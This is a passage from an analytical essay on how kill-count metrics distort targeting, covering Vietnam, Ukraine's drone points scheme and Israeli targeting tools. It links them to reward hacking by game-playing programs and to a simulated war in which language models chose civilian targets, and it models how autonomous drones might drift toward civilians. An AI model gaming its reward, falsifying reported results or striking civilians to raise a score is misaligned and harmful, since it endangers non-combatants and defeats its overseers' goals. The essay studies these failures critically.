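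Even the error rate depends on how "militant" is defined. Suppose that of every 100 people on a list, 90 are militants, six have a loose connection to a militant group and four have no connection. The error rate is 10 percent if the loosely connected people count as errors, and 4 percent if they count as militants.

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, reportedly suggests buildings rather than people as targets. The Israeli army has confirmed using it and, according to Dawn, said it helps "to produce targets at a fast pace". By mid-December 2023, Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The army said Gospel had reduced civilian casualties. But people familiar with the army's practices told The Washington Post, in an article the NZ Herald republished, that the army had greatly increased the number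 of civilian casualties it would accept. Some argued that automation had enabled this change by making it easy to generate many targets quickly, including low-level militants.

The Israeli army (IDF) rejected the main claims about Lavender in a statement to The Guardian. It said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and that commanders had to weigh the expected harm to civilians before each strike. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, also describe the tools as only a very preliminary part of the process.

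The army's statements show that it uses Gospel, values how quickly Gospel produces targets, and keeps a database on suspected militants. The claims about the size of Lavender's list, its error rate and the 20-second reviews come from anonymous testimony. Fortune said it could not verify the claims, and Longreads quoted the same investigation, so neither adds independent evidence. The Washington Post's interviews support the claim that Lavender scored people, though those sources were also unnamed.

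The army's denial contradicts the claim about scores, but both accounts of the reviews could be true, because the army described what its directives require and the officers described what they did. American commanders in Vietnam also carried cards telling them to use their firepower with care, but according to Simons they often left the cards in their pockets.

Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the Israeli military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication that the military corrected the model while it was in use. But Sylvia points out that the military has not given outsiders access to the systems, so they cannot establish exactly how the systems work. Heller expects deliberate misuse to leave a record, and a change of threshold may leave one too, but that record cannot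 settle the dispute while only the military can read it.

### Developers and buyers

If a company's next contract for autonomous weapons depends on their hit rate, the company gains when that rate rises for any reason. Suppose an army launches 100 drones. Jamming brings down 20, another 20 miss, and 60 hit something. Of those 60, 35 hit military vehicles, 15 hit civilian cars and 10 hit wrecks. The hit rate is 60 percent if every launch and every hit counts. It is 75 percent if the company leaves out the jammed drones, and 35 percent if it counts every launch but only the hits on military vehicles. All three figures are accurate, but the company has a reason to advertise the highest.

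The officials who run the programme may also prefer the highest figure, since a low one could suggest that they bought the wrong weapon. They could defend a generous definition without hoping for promotion, which would make them more like MACV's staff in 1967 than like a Colombian colonel. Graham defended a figure he did not believe because, as he later said, it was "the command position".

Developers and buyers are further from the killing than the Colombian soldiers were, and choosing a definition that improves the results is far less grave than murdering someone to raise a count. But it is also easier and much less risky. Buyers can correct some of the distortion, because a brigade that needs to stop tanks will notice if its drones keep hitting cars. That check does not protect civilians when hitting them does the buyer no harm.

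The motive also depends on the contract. The developer gains by making the weapon less selective if the buyer rewards hits and ignores misidentification, but gains by raising the threshold if the buyer heavily penalizes each civilian target, even though the weapon then misses more fighters. This is an inference from incentives, and the evidence for it is much weaker than the court records from Colombia. A buyer could weaken the motive by defining a valid target before the trials and having people with no stake in the sale classify what the weapon hit.

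## The pull towards easy and defenceless targets

A unit can raise its kill count by changing where it looks, even if it doesn't change how it defines the enemy. Fighters hide, move at night and shoot back, while farmers work in open fields. If killing either earns the same credit, a unit that wants a higher count has a reason to go where the farmers are.

### Operation Speedy Express

From December 1968 to May 1969, the US 9th Infantry Division fought to bring part of the Mekong Delta, mainly Kien Hoa province, under the South Vietnamese government's control. In *Pacification's Deadly Price*, an investigation for Newsweek, Buckley (1972) reported that 8,000 infantrymen searched the countryside but rarely met the enemy. The division therefore relied heavily on 50 artillery pieces, 50 helicopters and the Air Force, whose fighter-bombers made 3,381 strikes.

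The division claimed 10,899 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons, about one for every fifteen dead. Type Investigations puts American deaths at 267. According to HeraldNet's *Controversial Vietnam general urged body counts* (2009), subordinates said that the division's commander, General Julian Ewell, never ordered them to kill civilians but insisted on a higher body count.

In 1972 the Army's inspector general wrote that the exact number of civilian casualties seemed impossible to determine, but that "a fairly solid case" could be made for 5,000 to 7,000. An American official with long experience in the delta told Buckley that at least 5,000 of the dead were noncombatants. The official's estimate counts only deaths, while the inspector general's may include the wounded.

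The civilian hospital in Ben Tre, the provincial capital, treated 1,882 people for war wounds during the operation. American firepower had wounded 1,431 of them and the Viet Cong 451. In March 1969 the division claimed more than 3,000 kills, over a quarter of its total for the six months. That month the hospital admitted 343 people wounded by American fire, nearly a quarter of all such patients during the operation, and 25 wounded by the Viet Cong. One hospital's records cannot represent the whole operation, but around Ben Tre a record body count coincided with many wounded civilians.

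The division's defenders explained the missing weapons in several ways. One officer said that troops shot the Viet Cong before they could reach their weapons, and another that helicopter crews often caught unarmed enemies in open fields. MACV said that many guerrillas had no weapon of their own, and that a high percentage of the casualties occurred at night or were inflicted by helicopter units. Ira Hunt, Ewell's former chief of staff, said in 2006 that he found it "unbelievable" that people would shoot innocent civilians just to raise a body count. In a 1974 book, he and Ewell had denied any obsession with the count and argued that their methods had made the war less brutal. Hunt returned to the problem of retrieving weapons in a 2010 book, according to HistoryNet's *Praising ‘Unparalled’ Pioneers of Tactical Innovation*. Truthdig's *Mortal Sins of Omission*, a hostile review, notes that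 he presented the division's methods as a way to speed up pacification. By Buckley's account, the government did gain ground, and Viet Cong control fell from 45 to 24 percent of the province.

MACV was probably right that troops could not recover every weapon. Even if 7,000 of the claimed dead were civilians, the remaining 3,899 would outnumber the captured weapons by five to one, so lost weapons, unarmed guerrillas or invented kills must explain part of the gap. But Buckley found overwhelming evidence that nearly all the Viet Cong were well armed, so the whole gap is hard to explain unless many civilians were killed.

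Much of the killing could happen without anyone preferring civilian targets. According to a second Type Investigations article (2008), most of the civilians died alone or in small groups, when troops fired on them at night. John Paul Vann, who ran the American pacification effort in the delta, flew on some of the division's night missions and found that crews with early night-vision devices attacked any people, houses or water buffalo they saw. Louis Janowski, an adviser who had flown on similar helicopter missions, wrote in 1970 that if 8 percent of the people in an area were Viet Cong, about 8 percent of the people the Americans killed there were too.

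Janowski was describing a force that kills whomever it finds. Such a force will kill mostly civilians wherever civilians are the majority, and their share of the dead may even exceed their share of the population. Le Quan Cong, who commanded a Viet Cong platoon during the operation, later said that most of the dead were civilians, because civilians ran while his soldiers stayed in their fighting positions.

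The division could still find armed fighters. Major Edwin Deagle, an officer in one of its ten infantry battalions, calculated that his battalion accounted for 40 percent of the weapons captured, so the other nine averaged less than 7 percent each. Differences in terrain may explain some of this gap, but the gap suggests that much of the division got its kills from people who were easier to reach.

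An anonymous review for the Army's acting general counsel in 1970 found that where leave and decorations depended on the body count, the pressure to kill indiscriminately, or at least to report every dead Vietnamese as an enemy, was "practically irresistible". The division's total probably reflected both indiscriminate killing, which is a shift of targets, and false reporting, which is not.

### Points for drone strikes in Ukraine

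Ukraine's drone units also work under a kill metric, but people far from the fighting score the strikes. Under the Army of Drones Bonus programme, or ePoints, which began as a trial in 2024, units upload videos of their strikes. Analysts in a Kyiv office block check thousands of hits a day to decide whether each target was hit or destroyed. Units can spend their points on drones and other equipment in an online shop run by Brave1, a government agency. BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* describes the checks, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* adds that each claim needs at least two supporting videos. In one case, the attacking drone filmed a soldier until impact, and a surveillance drone then filmed his body.

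The point values are officially secret, but officials have given examples to the BBC, The Philadelphia Inquirer and Petrov (*Brave1 details evolving “ePoints” systems for decentralised procurement*).

| Result | Points |
|---|---|
| Soldier killed or gravely wounded | 2 at first, 6 by mid-2025, 12 since autumn 2025 |
| Soldier captured | ten times the points for a kill |
| Drone pilot killed or gravely wounded | twice the points for an infantryman (2026) |
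| Tank damaged or immobilised | 20 |
| Tank destroyed | 40 |
| Multiple rocket launcher destroyed | up to 50 |

If a destroyed tank was worth 40 points throughout, it first earned as much as twenty dead soldiers, then about seven, and now three or four. Brave1 says it raised the value of a soldier from 2 points to 6 because Russia was sending small groups forward on foot or on motorcycles. Its director gave a similar reason for the second rise, saying that Russian forces had pulled their equipment back from the front because drones were destroying it so quickly.

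Officials believe the changes worked. Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister behind the scheme, told the BBC, "When we change the point values, we can see how motivation changes." In *Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems, and other equipment* (2026), Ukraine's Ministry of Defence credits the later increase with "measurable improvements" and reports that more than 35,300 Russian troops were killed or seriously wounded in March 2026, a record.

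That record is weak evidence of how much effect the points had. Russia was sending masses of troops at Ukrainian positions, and its losses tend to rise in autumn and winter, when there is less natural cover. Higher points also gave units more reason to film and submit kills they would have made anyway. Fedorov's remark is more relevant here, because if units redirect their effort when the values change, they can also redirect it towards whatever earns the most points for the least work.

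One soldier, Dymytro, told the BBC that this was already happening. He complained that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and that some attacked Russian vehicles that were already disabled to earn more points. A disabled vehicle can't drive away, and units earn 20 points for damaging a tank and 40 for destroying one. A second strike can be useful, since a crew may be able to recover and repair a damaged tank, but it is a problem when the drone could have stopped one that was still moving.

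The BBC contacted more than a dozen units and got mixed answers. One soldier, Volodymyr, said the scheme helped his comrades replace lost equipment while inflicting losses on the enemy, and another said it motivated exhausted men. None of the complaints the BBC reported concerned attacks on civilians. This is some evidence that distant scorers and paired videos make civilians a poor source of points, although these checks would not stop a unit from choosing the soldiers who were easiest to attack.

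A score can also favour difficult work. A prisoner earns ten times as many points as a dead soldier, partly because Ukraine can exchange him. But a drone pilot may have only seconds to choose, and killing a soldier is usually far easier than capturing him. The soldier in the paired videos threw his hands above his head and ran when he saw the drone. The Philadelphia Inquirer described this as panic and did not say that he was trying to surrender. He seemed to be an infantryman, worth 12 points, and he was an easy target even if he was a lawful one.

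Ukraine has kept changing the scheme in 2026. The Ministry of Defence's *Updated e-Points system* announced points for snipers, army aviation and the mobile fire groups that shoot down drones, and a multiplier for innovative uses of unmanned systems. Литвин (2026) reported these additions at the end of March in *У 2026 році Міноборони покращило стимулювання захисників*. Units can also earn points without attacking anything, for instance by using a robot instead of soldiers for a supply run.

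Some of the changes seem designed to counter the pull of easy targets. Gazeta Digital's *Como funciona o sistema da Ucrânia que pontua soldados*, citing a Business Insider report, says that the programme first rewarded attacks on nearby infantry and tanks and now aims to encourage harder missions, including strikes on barracks and trucks. *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (Laichter, 2026) reports that the defence ministry announced the next change on 4 December. Air-defence units would earn five times as many points for a verified hit on a jet-powered Geran-4 or Geran-5 drone as for one on the slower piston-engine type.

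A fivefold reward for shooting down jet drones works only if it matches the added difficulty. If a jet drone takes three times as much effort to shoot down as a piston-engine one, crews who want points will look for jets. If it takes ten times as much, they will still earn more points for the same effort by targeting piston-engine drones. The ministry can watch what units do and adjust the values, but only for differences it notices.

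The ministry says its video-verified strike data already helps train AI models, so the points may also influence which targets appear most often in their training data.

### Game-playing programs that found easy points

Programs trained by reinforcement learning have learned to collect easy points in several games. The three best-known results date from 2016, 2019 and 2021, and researchers have since built far more capable systems. The results are still useful because in each case the program was trained on an ordinary score and behaved in a way its designers had not intended. Dharna and colleagues retell all three in their 2026 collection, one of them in a researcher's own words.

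In a 2016 experiment, researchers trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using the game's own score as the reward. They assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race, but the game also gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Dharna and colleagues think the program would probably not have learned to circle without the lagoon, or with the targets arranged slightly differently. Whether a score produces this behaviour therefore depends on the terrain as well as the scoring rule.

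The 2019 case is closer to combat. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of simulated battles, a separate learning program controlled each soldier on one side. The designers rewarded the programs for damaging an enemy's health or shield. One of the game's races, the Protoss, has shields that recharge over time. Mikayel Samvelyan, who led the work, recalls that the programs could have eliminated Protoss units but instead let their shields recover and damaged them again.

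A program that earns points for damage can score more by repeatedly stripping an enemy's shield than by killing it. Suppose an enemy has 100 points of health and 50 of shield. Killing it outright earns 150. Stripping the shield and letting it recharge earns 50 each time, for as long as the enemy survives. Dymytro's complaint about disabled vehicles is similar, because there too the attacker returns to a target it has already beaten, but the StarCraft programs also kept the enemy alive. A weapon that earned points for damage could do the same by crippling trucks that the enemy can repair and leaving the repair depot intact.

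In the dungeon game NetHack, the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom and return to the surface. Programs almost never manage this, so rewarding only success would teach them nothing. Developers commonly train them on the game's score instead, which gives points for killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. In the 2021 NetHack Challenge, many high-scoring programs stayed on the early levels, where monsters are generally weaker, and kept killing them instead of moving towards the amulet.

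Of the three examples, this is the closest to a unit that hunts where the enemy is weak. But the monsters were legitimate targets, and the programs went wrong by going no further. None of these games contained civilians, so they show that an optimizer will settle for easy points, but not that it will attack people its designers wanted it to spare.

### Why soldiers choose the weak, and why a machine might

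The soldiers in the delta had motives that no machine shares, including fear. The sergeant whose letters Type Investigations uncovered wrote that troops made unarmed civilians walk ahead of them to set off booby traps, because none of the soldiers wanted to be blown up. Tired troops may prefer whatever target is closest, and troops who have lost friends may take revenge on a village that had nothing to do with the deaths. The Colombian soldiers who killed homeless people chose them because they were less likely to have anyone who would make the army investigate.

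A machine favours easy targets because of penalties in its score or limits on its hardware. These include time, as for the drone that could kill nearly six porters in the time it took to kill one fighter, and energy. A drone with ten minutes of battery left may attack a nearby truck rather than a distant rocket launcher, which to an observer looks much like fatigue.

The possible loss of the aircraft can look like fear. Suppose a reusable drone earns one point for a kill and loses ten if it does not come back. Attacking an armed platoon gives it a 50 percent chance of a kill and a 10 percent chance of never returning, so the attack is worth

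0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.5

and the drone will avoid the platoon. If the programmers reduce the loss to two points, the same attack is worth 0.3 and the drone will make it. They can't change a soldier's fear this way. A drone that destroys itself when it attacks has no aircraft to save, but it gets only one attack, so it may still favour the target it is most likely to hit.

Optimizers do not seem to be inherently risk-averse. Dharna and colleagues describe Diplodocus, a program Meta AI introduced in 2022 to play the board game Diplomacy without talking. It often gave up areas that human players consider vital to attack elsewhere. Once, playing England, it abandoned its entire homeland and later took it back. Markus Zijlstra, an expert who played against it, thought its approach might improve his average result but disliked the risk of throwing away a good game. Dharna and colleagues explain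 that reinforcement learning favours a high average reward, while people often give more weight to the worst outcome.

Replacing soldiers with machines does remove some reasons for attacking the weak, as the human-weakness view holds. If attacks on armed targets score highly enough, a machine may attack them more readily than a soldier would. But time, energy and the price of the aircraft still matter, and any of them can make an unarmed person the better target.

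Replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons also removes some of the people who object to attacks. Robert Gard, who commanded the 9th Division's artillery, recalled refusing when Ewell wanted to shell a village from which mortars had fired. The sergeant described an artillery observer who told his company commander that he could not fire into a village because his map showed it in a protected area. These objections did not always succeed, but soldiers raised them even though no score counted them.

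### A drone over farmland

A hunting drone can shift to civilians even if its software contains no preference for them. Suppose an army gives a reusable drone a kill objective and lets it choose where to search. Over a wooded ridge, where fighters hide in cover, it earns 0.2 credited kills an hour, or one every five hours. Over nearby farmland there are no fighters, but the drone sees 20 civilians an hour, and its classifier mislabels 5 percent of them as fighters. If it attacks everyone it labels a fighter, always hits, and the scorer accepts the results, the farmland yields

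20 × 0.05 = 1.0

credited kills an hour. In ten hours the drone would kill two fighters over the ridge or ten civilians over the farmland, and the second result would look five times better.

The drone could end up targeting the farmers without recognizing them as civilians and deciding to kill them, just by learning that farmland produces more credited kills. It could learn this in training if the simulation included civilians and the classifier's mistakes, and if the reward counted apparent kills without checking who had died. During operations, a planning program could learn the same thing by comparing results from earlier flights. Even if the drones follow fixed rules, a commander who reads only the kill totals could send the next ten to the farmland.

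A better classifier weakens the pull but has to be very good to remove it. At a false-alarm rate of 2 percent the farmland still yields 0.4 credited kills an hour, twice as much as the ridge. The two places are equal at 1 percent, and the ridge is better only below that. In general, if k is the rate of credited kills against real fighters, n the number of civilians the drone sees in an hour and f the false-alarm rate, the farmland is more attractive whenever

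n × f > k

The false-alarm rate therefore has to be lower in crowded places. If the drone flew over a market and 200 civilians came into view each hour, the rate would have to fall below 0.1 percent.

An average error rate can also be misleading. Suppose the classifier mislabels 0.5 percent of the people on nine-tenths of the farmland and 5 percent in the remaining tenth, an orchard where workers carry long pruning poles. If people are spread evenly, the average is 0.95 percent, which seems to pass the test. But a drone that can choose where to search will go to the orchard, and if it sees 20 people an hour there, it will again be credited with 1.0 kills an hour. Testers who sample the whole area will therefore underestimate the drone's error rate in use, because optimization steers it to the places where errors are most common.

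The example is a theoretical model with invented numbers. Real drones miss, run out of bombs and draw attention, and most deployed weapons have too little autonomy to choose between a ridge and a farm. The example also assumes that fighters are rare and civilians common, as they were in the Mekong Delta. On a front line that civilians have left, a drone might see none for days.

### Ways to remove the pull

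The simplest remedy is to limit where the drone can search. If its area contains only the ridge and no civilians go there, n is zero and the drone gains nothing from the classifier's errors, though it might still waste bombs on rocks and animals. Dharna and colleagues suggest the same remedy for CoastRunners, where removing the lagoon would have stopped the program from circling in it.

The area must really be empty, though, which Vietnam's free-fire zones were not. It must also stay fixed. According to the sergeant, the battalion commander got angry and overrode the protected area on the artillery observer's map by falsely declaring that the company was in contact with the enemy, so that the observer would fire. A software boundary would prevent this unless the commander could move it.

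The army could instead leave the area open and stop crediting civilian kills. If α is again the chance that the scorer accepts a dead civilian as an enemy, the farmland yields n × f × α credited kills an hour. With 20 civilians an hour and 5 percent false alarms, it is no better than the ridge once α falls to 0.2, when the scorer rejects four out of five civilian kills. If the scorer rejects all of them, the farmland yields nothing.

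There is some evidence from a game that this works. Dharna and colleagues describe a program that learned to play Pokémon Red with a reward for seeing new images on the screen. It stayed in the starting town, where moving water and flowers kept producing images that counted as new. When its developer made the novelty test stricter, so that the animations no longer earned a reward, the program began to explore the rest of the map. But a correction may only expose the next weakness. After the StarCraft researchers stopped the programs from gaining from recharging shields, the programs found a way to break the simulator.

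The scorer also has to reject civilian kills in simulation, before the weapon is in use. If a drone learns during real operations that killing farmers earns no reward, it learns by killing farmers. Removing the incentive stops the drone from seeking out civilians it would mistake for targets, but it does not correct the mistakes, so the drone will still kill some civilians if its route crosses a place where they live.

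A second measurement can show when a score is rising for the wrong reason. In the delta, the count of captured weapons did this. Alexander Shimkin, who worked with Buckley, noticed the mismatch between kills and captured weapons in MACV's own documents and began to investigate. An army could compare a drone's kills with the weapons visible in the footage, as long as it did not also reward the drone for those weapons. Otherwise the drone could be rewarded for killing a farmer whose hoe looked like a rifle.

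An area-denial objective creates a different incentive, which depends on how the army scores it. If a weapon gets a point each time it turns someone back, farmers are good targets because they are numerous and easy to frighten. It could score more by letting people enter before driving them out, as the StarCraft programs let the shields recharge. If it instead gets a point for every hour the area stays empty, it gains nothing by letting people in. But it may fire on anyone near the boundary, since a farmer who walks in lowers its score as much as a soldier does.

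### Language models choosing targets in a simulated war

A language model used for planning could recommend a target even after correctly identifying it as civilian. Drinkall (2025) tested this in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* with 90 simulated crises set in three regions. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 acted for countries in a conflict and chose actions over several turns. Newer models have since superseded all three.

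Every model chose some civilian targets, breaking the rule in the laws of war that attackers must distinguish civilian objects from military ones. The rate of such breaches ranged from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90, so an army's choice of model could change the number nearly fourfold. Drinkall also scored each strike by the harm it would be expected to cause non-combatants. The average score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

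The models earned no points for kills, so the experiment shows that a model may choose civilian targets without a kill objective, perhaps to put pressure on an opponent. It cannot show that a kill objective would draw a model towards civilians, or that the models chose these targets because they were easy. The rise over time is also ambiguous, since a worsening crisis may lead a model to accept more harm whatever its objective.

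Drinkall does not claim to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave, and says that strategic decisions in a conflict rarely have one right answer. That second point matters less for deliberate attacks on civilian objects, which the law forbids, than for decisions about how much incidental harm to accept. The rates apply only to the three models and the scenarios tested, and later models could do better or worse.

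The closest evidence on quotas is still the 2026 experiment in which language models recorded invalid sales to reach a target, but it did not involve killing. A researcher could test the pull towards easy targets directly by running the same simulated war with and without points for kills, and offering the models both defended military targets and undefended civilian ones. If the models struck civilian targets more often when kills earned points, the points would be responsible. If defending the civilian targets then made those strikes rarer, the models would have been choosing them partly because they were easy.

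## Goals that the score leaves out

A weapon could attack only real enemies and report every hit correctly, and the army using it could still lose what it was fighting for. Even if the 1st Cavalry Division's count of enemy dead from Operation Masher was accurate, it left out the villages the Viet Cong returned to. Economists have studied the same problem in workplaces, where a worker who earns a bonus for one task spends less time on the others.

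### Rewarding one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) opens with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents argued that teachers would drill the tested skills and stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure.

In the economists' model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure only one. The result depends on whether more effort on one task makes effort on the other more costly to the worker. It usually does, because time spent on one is no longer available for the other. If the worker doesn't mind risk, the best reward for one more unit of the measured task is

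reward = B₁ − B₂ × d

where B₁ is what that unit is worth to the employer, B₂ is what a unit of the unmeasured task is worth, and d is how many units of the unmeasured task the worker gives up to produce it. Suppose a night's ambush is worth 3 to an army and a night guarding a village is worth 2. If each extra ambush displaces one night of guarding, the army should pay 1 for it. If it displaces a night and a half, the army should pay nothing.

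The number d is negative if guarding a village makes ambushes easier, perhaps because villagers reveal where guerrillas sleep. A reward for ambushes then encourages guarding too, so the army should set the reward above 3.

Sometimes any reward for one part of a job makes the overall result worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some work willingly without a bonus. Suppose a company commander will work ten hours a day for ordinary pay and doesn't mind how to divide them, so a superior asks for six hours guarding villages and four hunting guerrillas. If the army then rewards only hunting, the commander may work twelve hours and spend all of them hunting. If hunting achieves nothing lasting while the villages are unguarded, the result is worse despite the extra work. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that in a case like this the best contract pays a fixed wage, even if the worker is indifferent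 to risk.

Acemoglu and colleagues built their model of Colombian officers on this theory. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) extends the comparison to AI, arguing that people who design reward functions face much the same difficulty as people who draft contracts. Both lose part of a goal when they turn it into terms that someone can apply.

### Village security in Vietnam

PROVN, a 1966 internal study for the US Army's chief of staff, concluded that the critical actions in Vietnam took place in villages, districts and provinces. *Learning to Forget* quotes the study: "This is where the war must be fought." But the army neglected the villages after Operation Masher.

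One explanation is the body count. Guernica acknowledges that American officials produced many other statistics, but says that at the most basic level "everything came down to" the number of dead. Daddis disputes the belief that the body count was the army's only measure of progress.

The Americans did measure village security. Their advisers in each district filed monthly reports on security, governance and economic conditions for the Hamlet Evaluation System. A Foreign Service officer recalls in Small Wars Journal that a study team used these reports to estimate which side controlled the countryside between January 1967 and December 1969.

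Commanders can neglect something their headquarters measures if nobody rewards them for improving it. Advisers wrote the hamlet reports, while combat units reported the kills that affected their officers' promotion. Judging from how the two systems worked, a battalion commander probably had more to gain from a higher body count than from a safer hamlet.

Rewarding village security would also have been difficult, since officials did not agree on what that included. Prados writes in *The Conundrum of Pacification* that "pacification" had no generally accepted definition during the war, and that the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms still had no entry for it in 1974. Conrad Crane's review of Daddis describes an assessment system that "mistook effort for progress". According to Crane, the team that wrote a new American counterinsurgency doctrine in 2006 found measuring progress the hardest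 part of its work.

Policy may also have contributed to the neglect of pacification. Westmoreland's superiors had ranked attrition above securing the population, so units might have hunted guerrillas first even without a body count. Some historians also believe that American pacification was bound to fail, in which case neglecting it did less harm than PROVN suggested. The body count probably strengthened a preference that the strategy had already created, especially in the field, where it affected careers.

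### When a higher score starts to do harm

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more general result about a robot whose objective includes only some of the things people value. In the paper's model, people are better off when any of these things increases, but all of them draw on limited resources. The robot raises its score as far as those resources allow.

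At first this may help. Suppose an army has 100 patrols a week to divide between hunting guerrillas and guarding villages, and its real success is

√h + √v

where h is the number of patrols hunting and v the number guarding. The square roots represent diminishing returns, because the first few patrols on either task achieve more than the last few. With 10 patrols hunting and 90 guarding, success is 12.6. A planning program that earns points only for hunting begins to move patrols. At 50 hunting, success reaches 14.1, the highest possible. At 90 it is back to 12.6, and at 100 it has fallen to 10. The program's score has risen the whole time, and an army that checked the results halfway would have been pleased with it.

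The proof works for any number of goals. People can set any level of success as the minimum they will accept. Among all possible states of the world that meet this minimum, one gives the robot its highest score. The robot can still raise its score from there by taking a little from something its objective omits and using the resources for something the objective includes. The new state scores higher than every acceptable state, so it must be unacceptable. A robot that keeps raising its score will therefore fall below any minimum people set.

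This requires two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can ensure this if the benefit of adding more of anything, relative to the resources it uses, eventually shrinks towards zero. Second, at least one thing the score omits must be able to get bad enough. In the patrol example, the number of patrols guarding villages cannot fall below zero, so success never falls below 10. The loss could be much larger if unguarded villages went over to the enemy and supplied it with recruits.

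Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a program that recommends videos and articles. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, variety and the well-being of the community, but include only two of the four in its objective. Whichever two they choose, continued optimization eventually leaves the designers worse off than when they started.

The theorem does not predict how soon the harm will begin. It also assumes a robot that can keep reallocating resources until its score can go no higher. A mine cannot do this, and a drone with ten minutes of battery may land long before the harm begins. The model better fits a program that assigns a whole fleet of drones, or an army that moves money every year towards whatever produces the most kills.

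### Eurisko's disposable ships

An early example of an optimizer sacrificing something its score omitted comes from a war game of the early 1980s. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote a program called Eurisko that combined and revised rules of thumb, and he used it to design a fleet for a tournament of the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player had an imaginary budget of a trillion credits. Lenat's *Nature of Heuristics III* reports that Eurisko's fleet won the 1981 tournament and that a new one won in 1982 under changed rules.

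*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes the first fleet as 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, developed through about 10,000 simulated battles. In the opening match the opponent sank 50 of them but lost 19 of its own 20 ships. The game did not penalise crew deaths, so a fleet could lose more than half its ships and still win.

The 1982 rules made a fleet's agility more important, and a damaged ship could slow down the rest. Lenat writes in a companion article that one loophole in the new rules involved a damaged ship that fired on itself and sank to preserve the fleet's agility. A human admiral would presumably have thought of the sailors aboard, but the rules gave neither the program nor its rivals any reason to.

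Most people know the story from Gladwell (2009), who quotes Lenat as saying that Eurisko devised the tactic. Gladwell's article is unreliable on some details, such as its claim that the 1981 ships had "absolutely no defense", whereas Lenat's and Johnson's articles both describe heavy armour. Lenat's article from the 1980s does confirm that the self-sinking ship existed, but it does not establish how much of the idea was the program's. Lenat reviewed Eurisko's results each morning, corrected its mistakes, and credited the first victory 60 percent to himself and 40 percent to the program.

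A different scoring rule could have discouraged the tactic. *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982), a draft by someone who ran tournament games, proposed letting players abandon damaged ships but counting those ships, like destroyed ones, as total losses. The fleet that had lost the smaller share of its original value would win. Every ship a fleet sank itself would then have counted against it, though the loss of the crew still would not have.

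### An area-denial weapon and 950 farmers

An area-denial objective can leave out the people the weapon hits. Suppose 1,000 people walk towards a zone that an army wants to close. Fifty are fighters and 950 are farmers, and the weapon can't tell them apart. If it fires at once, it stops every fighter and hits all 950 farmers. If it warns people first, most farmers turn back, but it still hits 50 farmers, and 5 fighters get through. If it neither warns nor fires, all 50 fighters get through.

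In the weapon's objective, letting a fighter cross has a penalty of 1, and hitting a farmer has a penalty of w. If w is 0.01, hitting a hundred farmers adds the same penalty as letting one fighter cross. The table shows the total penalty, which the weapon is designed to keep low.

| What the weapon does | Fighters who cross | Farmers hit | Penalty at w = 0 | Penalty at w = 0.01 | Penalty at w = 1 |
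|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires at once | 0 | 950 | 0 | 9.5 | 950 |
| Warns first | 5 | 50 | 5 | 5.5 | 55 |
| Does nothing | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If the objective counts only crossings, firing at once is best. The weapon does equally well by warning people when

950w = 5 + 50w

which gives w = 5/900, or about 0.006. At any higher weight, firing at once is the worse choice. Few commanders would openly defend a lower one, since it would mean hitting 180 more farmers to stop one more fighter. But a programmer can set the weight to zero just by forgetting about farmers. A very high weight has its own cost to the army. Above 0.9, the weapon does best by never firing, and every fighter gets through.

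A sensible weight helps only if the scorer counts the farmers who are hit. If it records one in ten of them, the weight has to be ten times higher, about 0.06, to have the same effect. If the army treats the area as a free-fire zone and counts everyone inside as an enemy, the scorer records no farmers, and raising the weight has no effect.

### Surrender, the wounded and medics

The laws of war also protect medics, as well as fighters who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. A simple kill objective gives a point for killing any of them and nothing for sparing them. Ukraine's points scheme partly corrects this by awarding extra points for prisoners, but a weapon that cannot take prisoners would need a reward for holding fire or a rule requiring it.

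An area-denial objective can reward a weapon for killing the wounded, depending on a detail of its sensor that nobody chose for ethical reasons. Suppose the weapon earns a point for every minute the zone is empty, and a wounded man who cannot walk lies inside it, where his comrades cannot reach him for three hours. If the sensor counts only people who are warm or moving, killing him could earn the weapon nearly 180 points. If the sensor also counts bodies, killing him earns nothing, and the weapon scores higher by letting a medic carry him out.

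Medics would be at greater risk if the objective were to reduce the number of enemy fighters fit for battle. If a medic returns three wounded fighters to duty each month, killing the medic would remove more fighters over a month than killing a rifleman. A planner that could predict this would prioritize killing medics.

Designers could add a penalty for harming members of each protected group, but the weapon would also need to recognize them. A wounded man lying still may look much like a sniper on a heat camera. The same difficulty would arise in scoring the strike, so the penalty would be least reliable when the weapon was most likely to misidentify someone.

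### Whether machines neglect more than soldiers do

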